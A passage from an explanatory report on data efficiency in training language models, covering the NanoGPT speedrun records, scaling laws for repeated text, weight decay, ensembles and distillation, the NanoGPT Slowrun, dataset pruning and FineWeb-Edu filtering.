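The total depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on their final accuracy. The total also leaves out the computation used to develop a network, including the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

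OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did this work, lists similar gains elsewhere. For example, the transformer surpassed an older translation system with 61 times less training computation. Training costs in dollars can fall much further, because hardware also gets cheaper and is used more efficiently. By 2019, reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50 took 10 times less computation, but entrants in a public contest had already cut the dollar cost 184-fold.

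### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in language modelling, has produced an unusually detailed record of such gains. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other contributors, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

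Under the rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), entrants may not alter the training text or its order, but they may train on less of it and change the architecture, optimiser and batch size. NanoGPT Slowrun, a related contest, instead fixes the amount of text and allows far more computation.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and inventions made in the speedrun for 1.6. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Ideas rated shallow or moderate together gave a speedup of about 21-fold, and deeper ones added a further factor of about 1.5. One shallow idea, switching to a newly released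 library for computing attention, cut the time by 30%.

Much of the 31-fold gain therefore came from adopting techniques that already existed. Only one of the first 20 records depended on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The second record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model represents word positions. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by the team behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, averages the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. Counting only the 22 months of the contest would give more than sixfold a year.

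METR's categories are one researcher's judgements, made with the help of an AI system, and the public record leaves out failed ideas. The size of each step also depends on what earlier entrants had done. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes a similar contest for models of linked database tables, warns that successive records are not controlled comparisons.

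### Reading fewer tokens or processing them faster

Training time is the number of tokens divided by the number processed per second. A speedup is therefore the product of two factors:

T_old / T_new = (D_old / D_new) × (r_new / r_old)

T is the training time, D the number of tokens read and r the number of tokens processed per second. Only the first factor on the right measures data efficiency. Jordan and colleagues give the token counts for the baseline and for the state of the contest in October 2025, after 41 records:

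| | Baseline, May 2024 | Record of October 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 minutes | 2.345 minutes | 19.2 times |
| Tokens read | 10 billion | 0.73 billion | 13.7 times |
| Tokens per second | 3.7 million | 5.2 million | 1.4 times |

Most of the speedup came from training on less text. The newer program also needs less unique data, unlike the image networks that matched AlexNet in fewer epochs, because it trains on new text throughout and its instructions download only 900 million tokens. Model size may explain a little of the reduction. The contest limits the parameters active for each token, so an entrant can add large lookup tables from which the model uses only a few rows at a time.

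Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and other contributors introduced in the third record, is one source of the token saving. They estimate that it needs about 1.5 times fewer samples than the standard optimiser, Adam, and adds less than 2% to the training time. An ordinary update to a matrix of weights tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in most others. Muon evens this out. It takes the recent gradients for the matrix and repeatedly applies a formula that changes the update's size s in each direction to

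3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

Starting from s = 0.1, five rounds give about 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Directions of very different sizes end up between roughly 0.7 and 1.1, so the network also learns from directions that a few dominant ones would otherwise outweigh. Other AI developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

Some records come only from processing tokens faster. An AI system named Aster cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how the program uses the processor's memory, but the model learned no more from each token (*Aster*, 2026). In an unofficial run, a different way of cutting text into tokens nearly halved the vocabulary. This saved parameters and computation, but Jordan and colleagues note that it did not make the run more data-efficient.

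Many changes trade the number of training steps against the time each step takes. A student team led by the blogger djdumpling (2026) describes one in *modded nanoGPT WR*. Cutting the main training schedule from 1,440 to 1,410 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the loss then missed the target. The team added small adjustable gates that let the model remove redundant information from the output of its attention layers. With the gates, the model reached the target in 1,410 steps, but they added about 1.09 seconds, leaving a net gain of 0.55 seconds.

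*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* divides the speedup differently, into gains from less computation and gains from better use of the hardware. It estimates that better hardware use contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup over the whole contest. This estimate relies on AI systems that worked out the amount of computation from the record logs. The baseline software was already efficient, so there was less left to gain from engineering than there would have been in 2019.

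The balance between data and speed differs in other contests. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, where entrants train a small model to make predictions from tables, the record is 81 times faster than the baseline and uses 22 times fewer artificial datasets, so it spends about 3.7 times less time on each dataset on average. In the contest for linked database tables, the record needed 100 training updates where the reference program needed 10,500, but it was only 8.1 times faster. Checking the result took 60% of the record run's five minutes. Both programs were checked only at intervals, so they may have reached the target sooner than their recorded times.

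### The track that counts training steps

One track of the NanoGPT speedrun scores entries by the number of training steps they need to reach the same loss of 3.28, with no limit on time. Entrants may change the optimiser, the starting values of the parameters and settings such as the learning rate. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which used the track to test AI research agents, reports that the dataset, batch size and architecture stay fixed and that each step may process its batch only once. Fewer steps therefore mean proportionally fewer tokens.

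The gains here are much smaller. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two AI coding agents work on the problem for about two weeks. The original target was 3,500 steps, the best human entry had reached 2,990, and the better agent reached 2,930. Measured from the original target, the data-efficiency factor is about 1.19. The starting program already used Muon, and the track's rules forbid changes to the architecture, so this figure covers only later improvements to the optimiser and its settings.

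The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used some 14,000 processor hours to improve on the human record by 2%. They were good at combining and tuning known methods, but they could not beat the baseline when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas.

With so many attempts, some runs will reach the target early by luck. Prime Intellect therefore required results to pass a statistical test. *Prime Agent* (2026), which used the same task a few months later, describes the check as an average over eight runs with different random starting points. Averaging protects against a single lucky run, but not against gradually fitting the method to the same held-out text.

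### Later records and larger models

The main-track record has kept falling since March 2026. The gates lowered it to 81.2 seconds in May. According to a post by Yiping Wang, collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June, which would make the total speedup about 35-fold.

At this level, differences between machines can exceed the gain from a new idea. The previous record was about 81.8 seconds, but the same program took 85.9 seconds on the H100 machine that djdumpling's team rented. The loss also varies from run to run, so the rules require enough runs to show that the average meets the target. The organisers waived this requirement for changes that affect only processing speed, and later found that at least two such records, and probably four, had missed the target with an average loss of about 3.281. They let the records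 stand because an unrelated change to the program had probably raised the loss.

The methods also work on somewhat larger models. When Jordan scaled the small-track program up to 350 million parameters in January 2025, training time at that size fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 12, compared with the factor of 15 the small track had reached by then. An earlier version, about 3.5 times faster than the baseline at 124 million parameters, cut the cost of matching a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5. These last two factors are only roughly comparable, because the larger run had to match a score on the language test HellaSwag instead of a loss.

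Even 1.5 billion parameters is small for a language model, and Jordan and colleagues expect some of the tricks not to scale. The short training time also favours certain methods. djdumpling's team tried several optimisers that average over many past steps, but they were still warming up when the run ended after about 1,500 steps. Such methods might do better in a longer run, while settings tuned for 80 seconds of training might do worse. The 13.7-fold data saving was measured at one model size and one target loss, so it does not show whether the new methods steepen the learning curve or only shift it.

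## Using more computation in place of more data

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year (Sevilla and Roldán), while the stock of text on the web grows 3% a year (Villalobos and colleagues). At these rates, a developer who keeps to about 20 tokens per parameter would double both the size of the model and the amount of training text every year. After five years, the developer would need 32 times as much text, but the stock would have grown by only 16%.

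Kim and colleagues asked how best to train a model when the amount of text is fixed and computation is unlimited. With ordinary training methods, training on the same text more times eventually makes the results worse, and so does using a larger model.

### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same number of fresh tokens. Later epochs add less and less. Their scaling law treats repeated text as a smaller amount of new text:

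effective data = U + η × (D − U)

The effective amount of data is U + η(D − U), where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number of tokens processed, and η is the average value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. This value ranges from 0, when repeats are worthless, to 1, when they are as good as fresh text, and it falls as the number of epochs rises. The effective amount of data replaces D in a formula like Chinchilla's.

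Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured η without fitting such a law. They trained models of the same size for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text and found how much of it gave the same loss as training on repeated text. When models read a billion unique tokens four times, η was 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with a billion. The four billion tokens processed were therefore worth about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for the smaller model and 2.8 billion for the larger. At both sizes, a second epoch alone was worth nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text.

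The number of useful epochs also depends on how many tokens the model processes per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's main experiments, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

The effective-data formula has a flaw, because η cannot be negative and repetition can therefore never do harm. In practice it often does. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Kim and colleagues also saw the loss rise after too many epochs, and they note that Muennighoff and colleagues had left out most such runs when fitting their formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), trained models on 50 million to 6 billion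 unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. They add a penalty to the loss that grows with

(R − 1) × N / U

where R is the number of epochs and N the number of parameters. The penalty is large when a big model reads a small text many times. In Chai and Xiong's data, a law with a penalty of this kind had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data formula.

With such a penalty, more computation on a fixed text helps only up to a point. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, any further computation raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more epochs. Training on one part of the text several times in a row before moving to the next also raised the loss, by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of loss per byte of text), compared with spreading the repeats out.

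Chai and Xiong kept the rest of the training method the same, so their limit applies to that method. Other methods can use more computation on the same text.

### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. They first tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size and left weight decay at its usual value of 0.1. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the lowest loss was 3.75. Most of the models had more parameters than the text had tokens, so they could overfit by memorising it.

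Because weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a parameter stays large only if the gradients from many batches keep moving it in the same direction, which is less likely for a detail that occurs in a single document. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the other settings:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs, usual weight decay (0.1) | Best number of epochs, tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
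|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

The models could now use twice as many epochs, and larger models did better again. The loss followed the curve

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. Because computation is unlimited in this setting, Kim and colleagues compare methods by the limit of the fitted curve, here 3.43. They estimate that ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much data to reach it. The largest model they trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, already had a factor of 2.09, so this estimate does not depend much on extrapolation.

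### Ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues combined three 300-million-parameter models into an ensemble, which had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li offers an explanation. Data often contain several clues to the right answer, and one network tends to learn only some of them, while networks with different starting points learn different ones.

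The best settings for an ensemble member differ from those for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay makes it overfit more, but lowers the ensemble's estimated loss with unlimited members from 3.34 to 3.27. If the size of the members also grows without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17, which gives the data-efficiency factor of 5.17.

That factor depends on several successive curve fits. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to ensembles of one to five members and took its limit. They then fitted a second curve to those four limits and took its limit. They read the factor off a third curve, for ordinary training, fitted to four dataset sizes from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. For single models, a simpler case, repeating the runs with other random starting points changed the estimated limit by up to 0.02. With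 their fitted constants, an error of 0.02 in the final limit of 3.17 would change the factor by about 0.35. The factor of 3.75 for the five-model ensemble is firmer evidence, because they trained that ensemble.

Distillation removes most of the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model, the student, on that text mixed with the original. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained in the usual way. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher helped, as a student of the same size trained on the real text and the teacher's text reached a loss of about 3.43. All the information in the generated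 text came from the same 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger saving, 17.5 times, on mathematical text. In this experiment they continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical web pages. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

| Training | Tokens available | Average accuracy |
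|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 24.3% |
| Default settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated epochs | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Default settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

Strong weight decay did not help here. Smaller batches, which give more training steps from the same text, alone accounted for nearly four of the ten points gained over the default settings. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches, so the comparison is between a tuned method and an untuned one. The data-saving factor is also roughly the ratio of the two dataset sizes, so the true saving would be smaller if the default method had levelled off well before 73 billion tokens.

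### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs, the research group where Mandal and colleagues developed q0, runs an open contest that has pushed the same ideas further. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Entrants in the unlimited track may use up to 64 H100 processors for seven days, and other tracks allow eight processors for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

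The starting program, from February 2026, was a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and a weight decay of 1.6. While developing it, Q Labs confirmed the finding of Kim and colleagues. Without enough regularisation, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than one with 2.7 billion, but with heavy weight decay the larger model did better.

The table covers the unlimited track. The factors come from the same nanochat reference curve that Mandal and colleagues use for q0. The processor hours are calculated as if all the listed processors ran for the whole listed time.

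| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | H100 hours | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 4 March | Better architecture, in two records | 3.185 | 57 | 6.4 |
| 5 March | Each model trains 1.5 times as long | 3.166 | 85 | 6.9 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0 |
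| 13 March | Ten models, some layers run repeatedly | 3.089 | 309 | 8.9 |
| 19 March | More repetition of layers, larger models, tuning | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
| 31 March | 20 models, averaging of probabilities | 3.024 | 1,470 | 11.0 |
| 23 April | More models and several refinements | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

The factor roughly tripled in two months, while processor time grew about 350-fold. Better design also contributed a lot. Early architecture changes raised the factor from 5.2 to 6.4 with almost no extra processor time.

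The effect of design is clearer in the one-hour track, because its time limit stayed the same. Entrants lowered the loss there from 3.402 to 3.195 by late April, which raises the factor from 3.9 to 6.1. The eight-model ensemble of February gained less with nearly nine times the computation. Several changes contributed to the entrants' gain. Reshuffling the text before every epoch lowered the loss by 0.026, connections that carry signals from early layers to late ones lowered it by 0.021, and averaging the parameters over recent training steps, along with some tuning, lowered it by 0.018.

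Running layers repeatedly is another way to use more computation without adding parameters. When Q Labs announced the tenfold saving in March, its models had 30 layers. Halfway through training, the program began to send each input through the first 25 layers, then four more times through layers 16 to 25, and then through the final five. Each input passed through 70 layers, although the model stored parameters for only 30. Q Labs found it important not to repeat the last few layers.

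In June, Mandal and colleagues reached a loss of 2.987, a factor of 12.9, with a larger version of q0. The method gets many different models from one long run. At the start of every two-epoch cycle, q0 raises the learning rate to move the model away from its previous solution, then lowers the rate and saves a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. The record result used five runs of 96 cycles each, for a total of 960 epochs and 480 copies. In the smaller version with 256 epochs, removing the training on earlier copies' predictions raised the loss from 3.003 to 3.028 and lowered the factor from 12.0 to 10.8.

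At the end, q0 fits a weight for each copy on a small set of held-out text. A copy with a higher individual loss can be more useful to the ensemble than one with a lower loss. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02. Their losses are 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30, but averaging the probabilities first gives 0.26 and a loss of 1.35. If both models had given the token the same probability, averaging would not have reduced the loss. When q0 chose eight copies for a small ensemble, only two were among the eight with the lowest individual losses, and the others helped by making different mistakes.

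The factors of 12.9 for q0 and 5.17 for Kim and colleagues measure data savings against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare with ordinary training that already repeats its text and uses the best model size. q0 is compared with the nanochat reference models, which do much worse with little data and have a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens. The reference curve also flattens towards the end, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in data. Between 1 and 1.2 billion tokens, an improvement of 0.01 in loss raises the factor by almost 0.5.

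### Hiding parts of the text

Repeated text becomes more useful if the model has to solve a slightly different problem each time. Training a diffusion language model involves hiding a random share of the tokens in each passage and having the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens change from one epoch to the next, much as image augmentation crops or recolours a photograph differently each time.

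In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues reported that diffusion models learn better from scarce text than ordinary models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that it largely depends on weak regularisation. They trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
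|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The remaining gap does not show that the ordinary model is better, because a diffusion model's published loss is only an upper limit on its true loss. The two kinds of model were also about equal at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

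Hiding tokens still helps ordinary models a little when they are also trained with strong weight decay. When Xu and colleagues trained models on both intact and partly hidden text, the improvement in loss grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The method also worked on computer code, with settings chosen on ordinary text. Xu and colleagues suggest that hidden tokens make it harder for a model to recognise a passage by some rare detail and recall what follows. The method needs extra computation during training, but not when the model is used.

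### Training first on something other than language

A developer with spare computation could also train a model on artificial patterns before training it on text. Programs can generate unlimited amounts of these patterns, such as strings of matched brackets or the changing grids of cellular automata, in which each cell's new value depends on its neighbours. The hope is that the model learns general skills, such as tracking nested structures, and then needs less text to learn a language.

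Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, compared training on artificial patterns with repeating the text. They fixed the text at 100 million tokens and the total computation at 10^18 FLOP, and used up to 10% of that computation on the artificial patterns. Repeating the text gave a lower loss than every artificial dataset they tried. However, with models of 561 to 708 million parameters, 10^18 FLOP allows only about three epochs, and at that point repeated text is still nearly as good as new text. The comparison does not cover models that have already trained on the text 50 times.

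Stern and colleagues also tested adding the artificial patterns to a full run on text. The patterns improved a 336-million-parameter model trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared at a billion tokens. Some earlier gains came from a weak baseline. With the original settings, training first on cellular automata lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 5.4%. Smaller starting values for the token representations then improved the model that skipped this stage enough to close the gap.

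Models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the loss on language.

### Ability, scale and price

Most of these results measure loss. The few ability tests point in the same direction, but they are imprecise. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and looked at three simple question-answering benchmarks only afterwards. Their best ensemble did 9% better on average than their best model with ordinary regularisation. On the same benchmarks, the larger version of q0 had a factor of 16.0 for average accuracy.

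The individual scores are less steady. When Mandal and colleagues increased training from 256 to 960 epochs, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 68.2% to 67.7%, and its data-efficiency factor fell from 17.0 to 14.7. The reference models gained only about two percentage points on PIQA when their data doubled from 1 to 2 billion tokens, and the statistical error of each score is about one point, so a factor based on such a test can change a lot by chance. The larger q0 answered 49% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy correctly, so these experiments provide little evidence about abilities that only appear in much stronger models.

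The datasets are also tiny compared with those used to train large models. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at four dataset sizes, but the largest was 1.6 billion tokens. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens to make it practical for entrants to try unusual methods, and describes the behaviour at larger scales as an open question.

As the number of epochs grows, each further saving in data takes much more computation. The next table uses the results of Mandal and colleagues for models of 1.8 billion parameters. Its last column divides the increase in tokens processed since the row above by the increase in the number of fresh tokens that would give the same result.

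| Training on 100 million tokens | Total epochs | Fresh tokens needed by the reference models | Extra tokens processed per extra token saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 1 | 231 million | – |
| One model, ordinary training | 4 | 403 million | 1.8 |
| q0 | 256 | 1,196 million | 32 |
| Larger q0 | 960 | 1,287 million | 775 |

The first few epochs require little extra computation per token saved, while the last step requires over 400 times as much. These figures are too low for q0 because they leave out the computation for the earlier copies that serve as teachers.

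A developer whose computation grows fourfold a year could train for 256 epochs instead of one after four years. Using that computation at 20 tokens per parameter would require 16 times as much text. In the Slowrun setting, going from one epoch of ordinary training to the 256-epoch ensemble raised the text's effective size from 231 to 997 million tokens, a factor of about 4.3. If large collections behaved the same way, which nobody has tested, repetition and ensembles would still leave a nearly fourfold shortfall.

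## Using better data in place of more data

Repetition and ensembles use more computation to get more out of the same text. Developers can also select or rewrite the text. A network learns far more from some examples than from others, so a small, well-chosen training set can match a larger one. Rewriting a page can also make it more useful for training.

### Pruning a dataset

Error falls slowly as data grow, partly because many new examples repeat what a network has already learned. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied what happens when researchers discard the redundant ones. Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" has to learn the teacher's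 rule from them. The pruning rule has four steps:

1. Train a trial student briefly on all the examples.
2. Compute each example's margin, y × (w · x), where x is the input, y is its label and w is the list of the trial student's weights. A large margin marks an easy example, and a small or negative one marks a hard example.
3. Keep the fraction f of the examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on those examples.

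Keeping the hardest examples works well when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, it does worse than discarding examples at random, and keeping the easiest examples works better. A model with little data still has to learn roughly where the boundary between the two classes lies, and easy examples show this. Hard examples help refine the boundary later. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

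With randomly chosen examples, the student's error is inversely proportional to their number, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples. Pruning the collection to a fixed fraction lowers the error quickly at first, but then the same power law returns. To beat the power law, researchers must discard a larger share of the collection as it grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each further tenfold cut takes only a roughly fixed number of extra examples. But the original collection has to grow faster than the pruned one, so the method saves training examples without reducing the number that someone must collect.

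The exponential curve also requires an accurate ranking. If the trial student's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

The results on ImageNet were more modest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring difficulty and found that most worked poorly at that scale. The best ones matched the accuracy of the full dataset with about 80% of the photographs, a data-efficiency factor of 1.25. One of these scores measures how much a network's chance of labelling a photograph correctly rises when the photograph is in the training set, which takes a lot of computation. A score that needs less computation groups the photographs by visual similarity, without using labels, and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. It worked about as well as long as at least 70–80% of the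 data was kept.

ImageNet may be difficult to prune because people had already removed many uninformative images from it. Pruning saved more when a network had first been trained on other data. For example, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection did as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

In some of these experiments, error fell faster than a power law, but that doesn't establish that heavy pruning can keep steepening the curve. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by such scores generally fails when 30% or less of the data remains. This range matters most because maintaining the theory's exponential curve requires ever heavier pruning.

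### How FineWeb-Edu selects web pages

Raw web text contains far more waste than ImageNet. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into FineWeb and a smaller collection named FineWeb-Edu. The text in the NanoGPT contests comes from FineWeb.

| Step | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
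| Extraction | A program takes the main text from each page's code and drops menus and other boilerplate | – |
| Basic filtering | Rules remove adult sites, pages not in English and highly repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates | A program finds near-identical pages within each snapshot and keeps one | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Filters remove pages with, for example, too many short or duplicated lines | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
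| Educational filter | A classifier scores each page from 0 to 5, and only pages scoring at least 3 remain | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

To find duplicates without comparing every pair of pages in full, the program gives each page 112 short numerical fingerprints in 14 groups of eight. If two pages share a proportion s of their five-word sequences, each fingerprint matches with probability s. The program treats the pages as duplicates when all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

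1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This is about 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and almost 100% for s = 0.9.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed them across all the snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages may be more likely to reappear. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another collection in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. Training on a random sample gave an average score of 44.4 on 22 tests, compared with 41.7 for a sample taken after removing all duplicates.

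For the last step, Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 pages for educational value. Penedo and colleagues prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They used 410,000 of the ratings to train a much smaller classifier and the rest to check it. Classifying all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The amount of text kept depends heavily on the threshold, and a minimum score of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

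### The measured saving

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and accuracy on ARC's science questions from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, a rival web collection, needed about 300 billion for a similar score, so the data-efficiency factor is about 7.9. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the factor comes from comparing models that were not far above chance.

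The comparison also counts only the text used for training. FineWeb-Edu keeps about one token in 11.5, so getting 38 billion tokens takes about 440 billion tokens of FineWeb. The filter greatly reduced the training computation, but it required more collected text than the 300 billion tokens used to train the other model.

A larger study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), fitted scaling laws to over 500 models and introduced BETR, a filter that ranks web pages by their similarity to questions from chosen benchmarks. On the ten benchmarks BETR targeted, training on the same web collection without the filter took an average of 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance. This multiplier was 10.4 for ARC-Easy and 5.2 for MMLU, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Filtering may help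 most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents.

### Filters tuned to the tests

One objection to these results is that a filter may only teach a model what the tests cover. The same study tested this by training models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens chosen in different ways. DCLM-Baseline, the standard for comparison, uses a classifier to find pages that resemble online explanations and examples of instructions with answers.

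| Filter | Average score on the ten main tests | Average score on 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten main tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting data to match the ten tests raised scores on those tests and lowered them on others, so part of the gain was specialisation. But the filter aimed at the other 39 tests also did slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on these ten, so selection can improve general ability if its targets are varied enough. Leaked answers explain little of the gain, because BETR used the benchmarks' training questions, not their test questions, and removing web pages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

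Results can also differ between benchmarks and loss. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined classifiers that separate a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

score = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. A document can score highly because it is unusual on the web, even if it is not typical of the good set. In their experiments, stricter filtering generally raised benchmark accuracy, but beyond a certain point it often increased the loss on the good set itself. Such a filter works mainly by removing noise, so calling its output "high-quality" says little about which other texts a model will predict well. FineWeb-Edu, for instance, led to better predictions of Wikipedia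 and academic papers than FineWeb did, but worse predictions of forum posts and general web pages.

### When computation is plentiful

The best filter also depends on the training computation. For BETR, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, while keeping 30% worked best at 10^23. The fitted rule is

percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the training computation in FLOP. Continued further, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, though a different curve may fit better near that point. The rule applies to models of the best size for their computation. When the model size stays fixed and training gets longer, the best filter loosens much more slowly.

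A rough calculation with FineWeb-Edu shows why filtering loses its advantage as developers process more data. Suppose each FineWeb-Edu token is as useful for training as eight ordinary FineWeb tokens. Its 1.3 trillion tokens are then as useful as about 10 trillion ordinary ones, but FineWeb has 15 trillion. A developer who can process only a trillion tokens would do better with the filtered text, but one who can process all of FineWeb would do better with that than with a single pass over FineWeb-Edu.

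Repeating filtered data can make up for having less of it. By Chai and Xiong's measurement for billion-parameter models, four passes over FineWeb-Edu would be worth about as much as one pass over 2.8 times as much fresh text, or 29 trillion ordinary tokens. Fang and colleagues tested repetition directly on DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly the best tenth of a larger collection, RefinedWeb. At several compute budgets, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over all of RefinedWeb, provided that they increased weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the usual weight decay raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523.

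This works only if the filtered set is large enough. A developer with still more computation could also repeat the unfiltered text, and Fang and colleagues expect that a few passes over this larger collection would then work better than repeating the filtered set.

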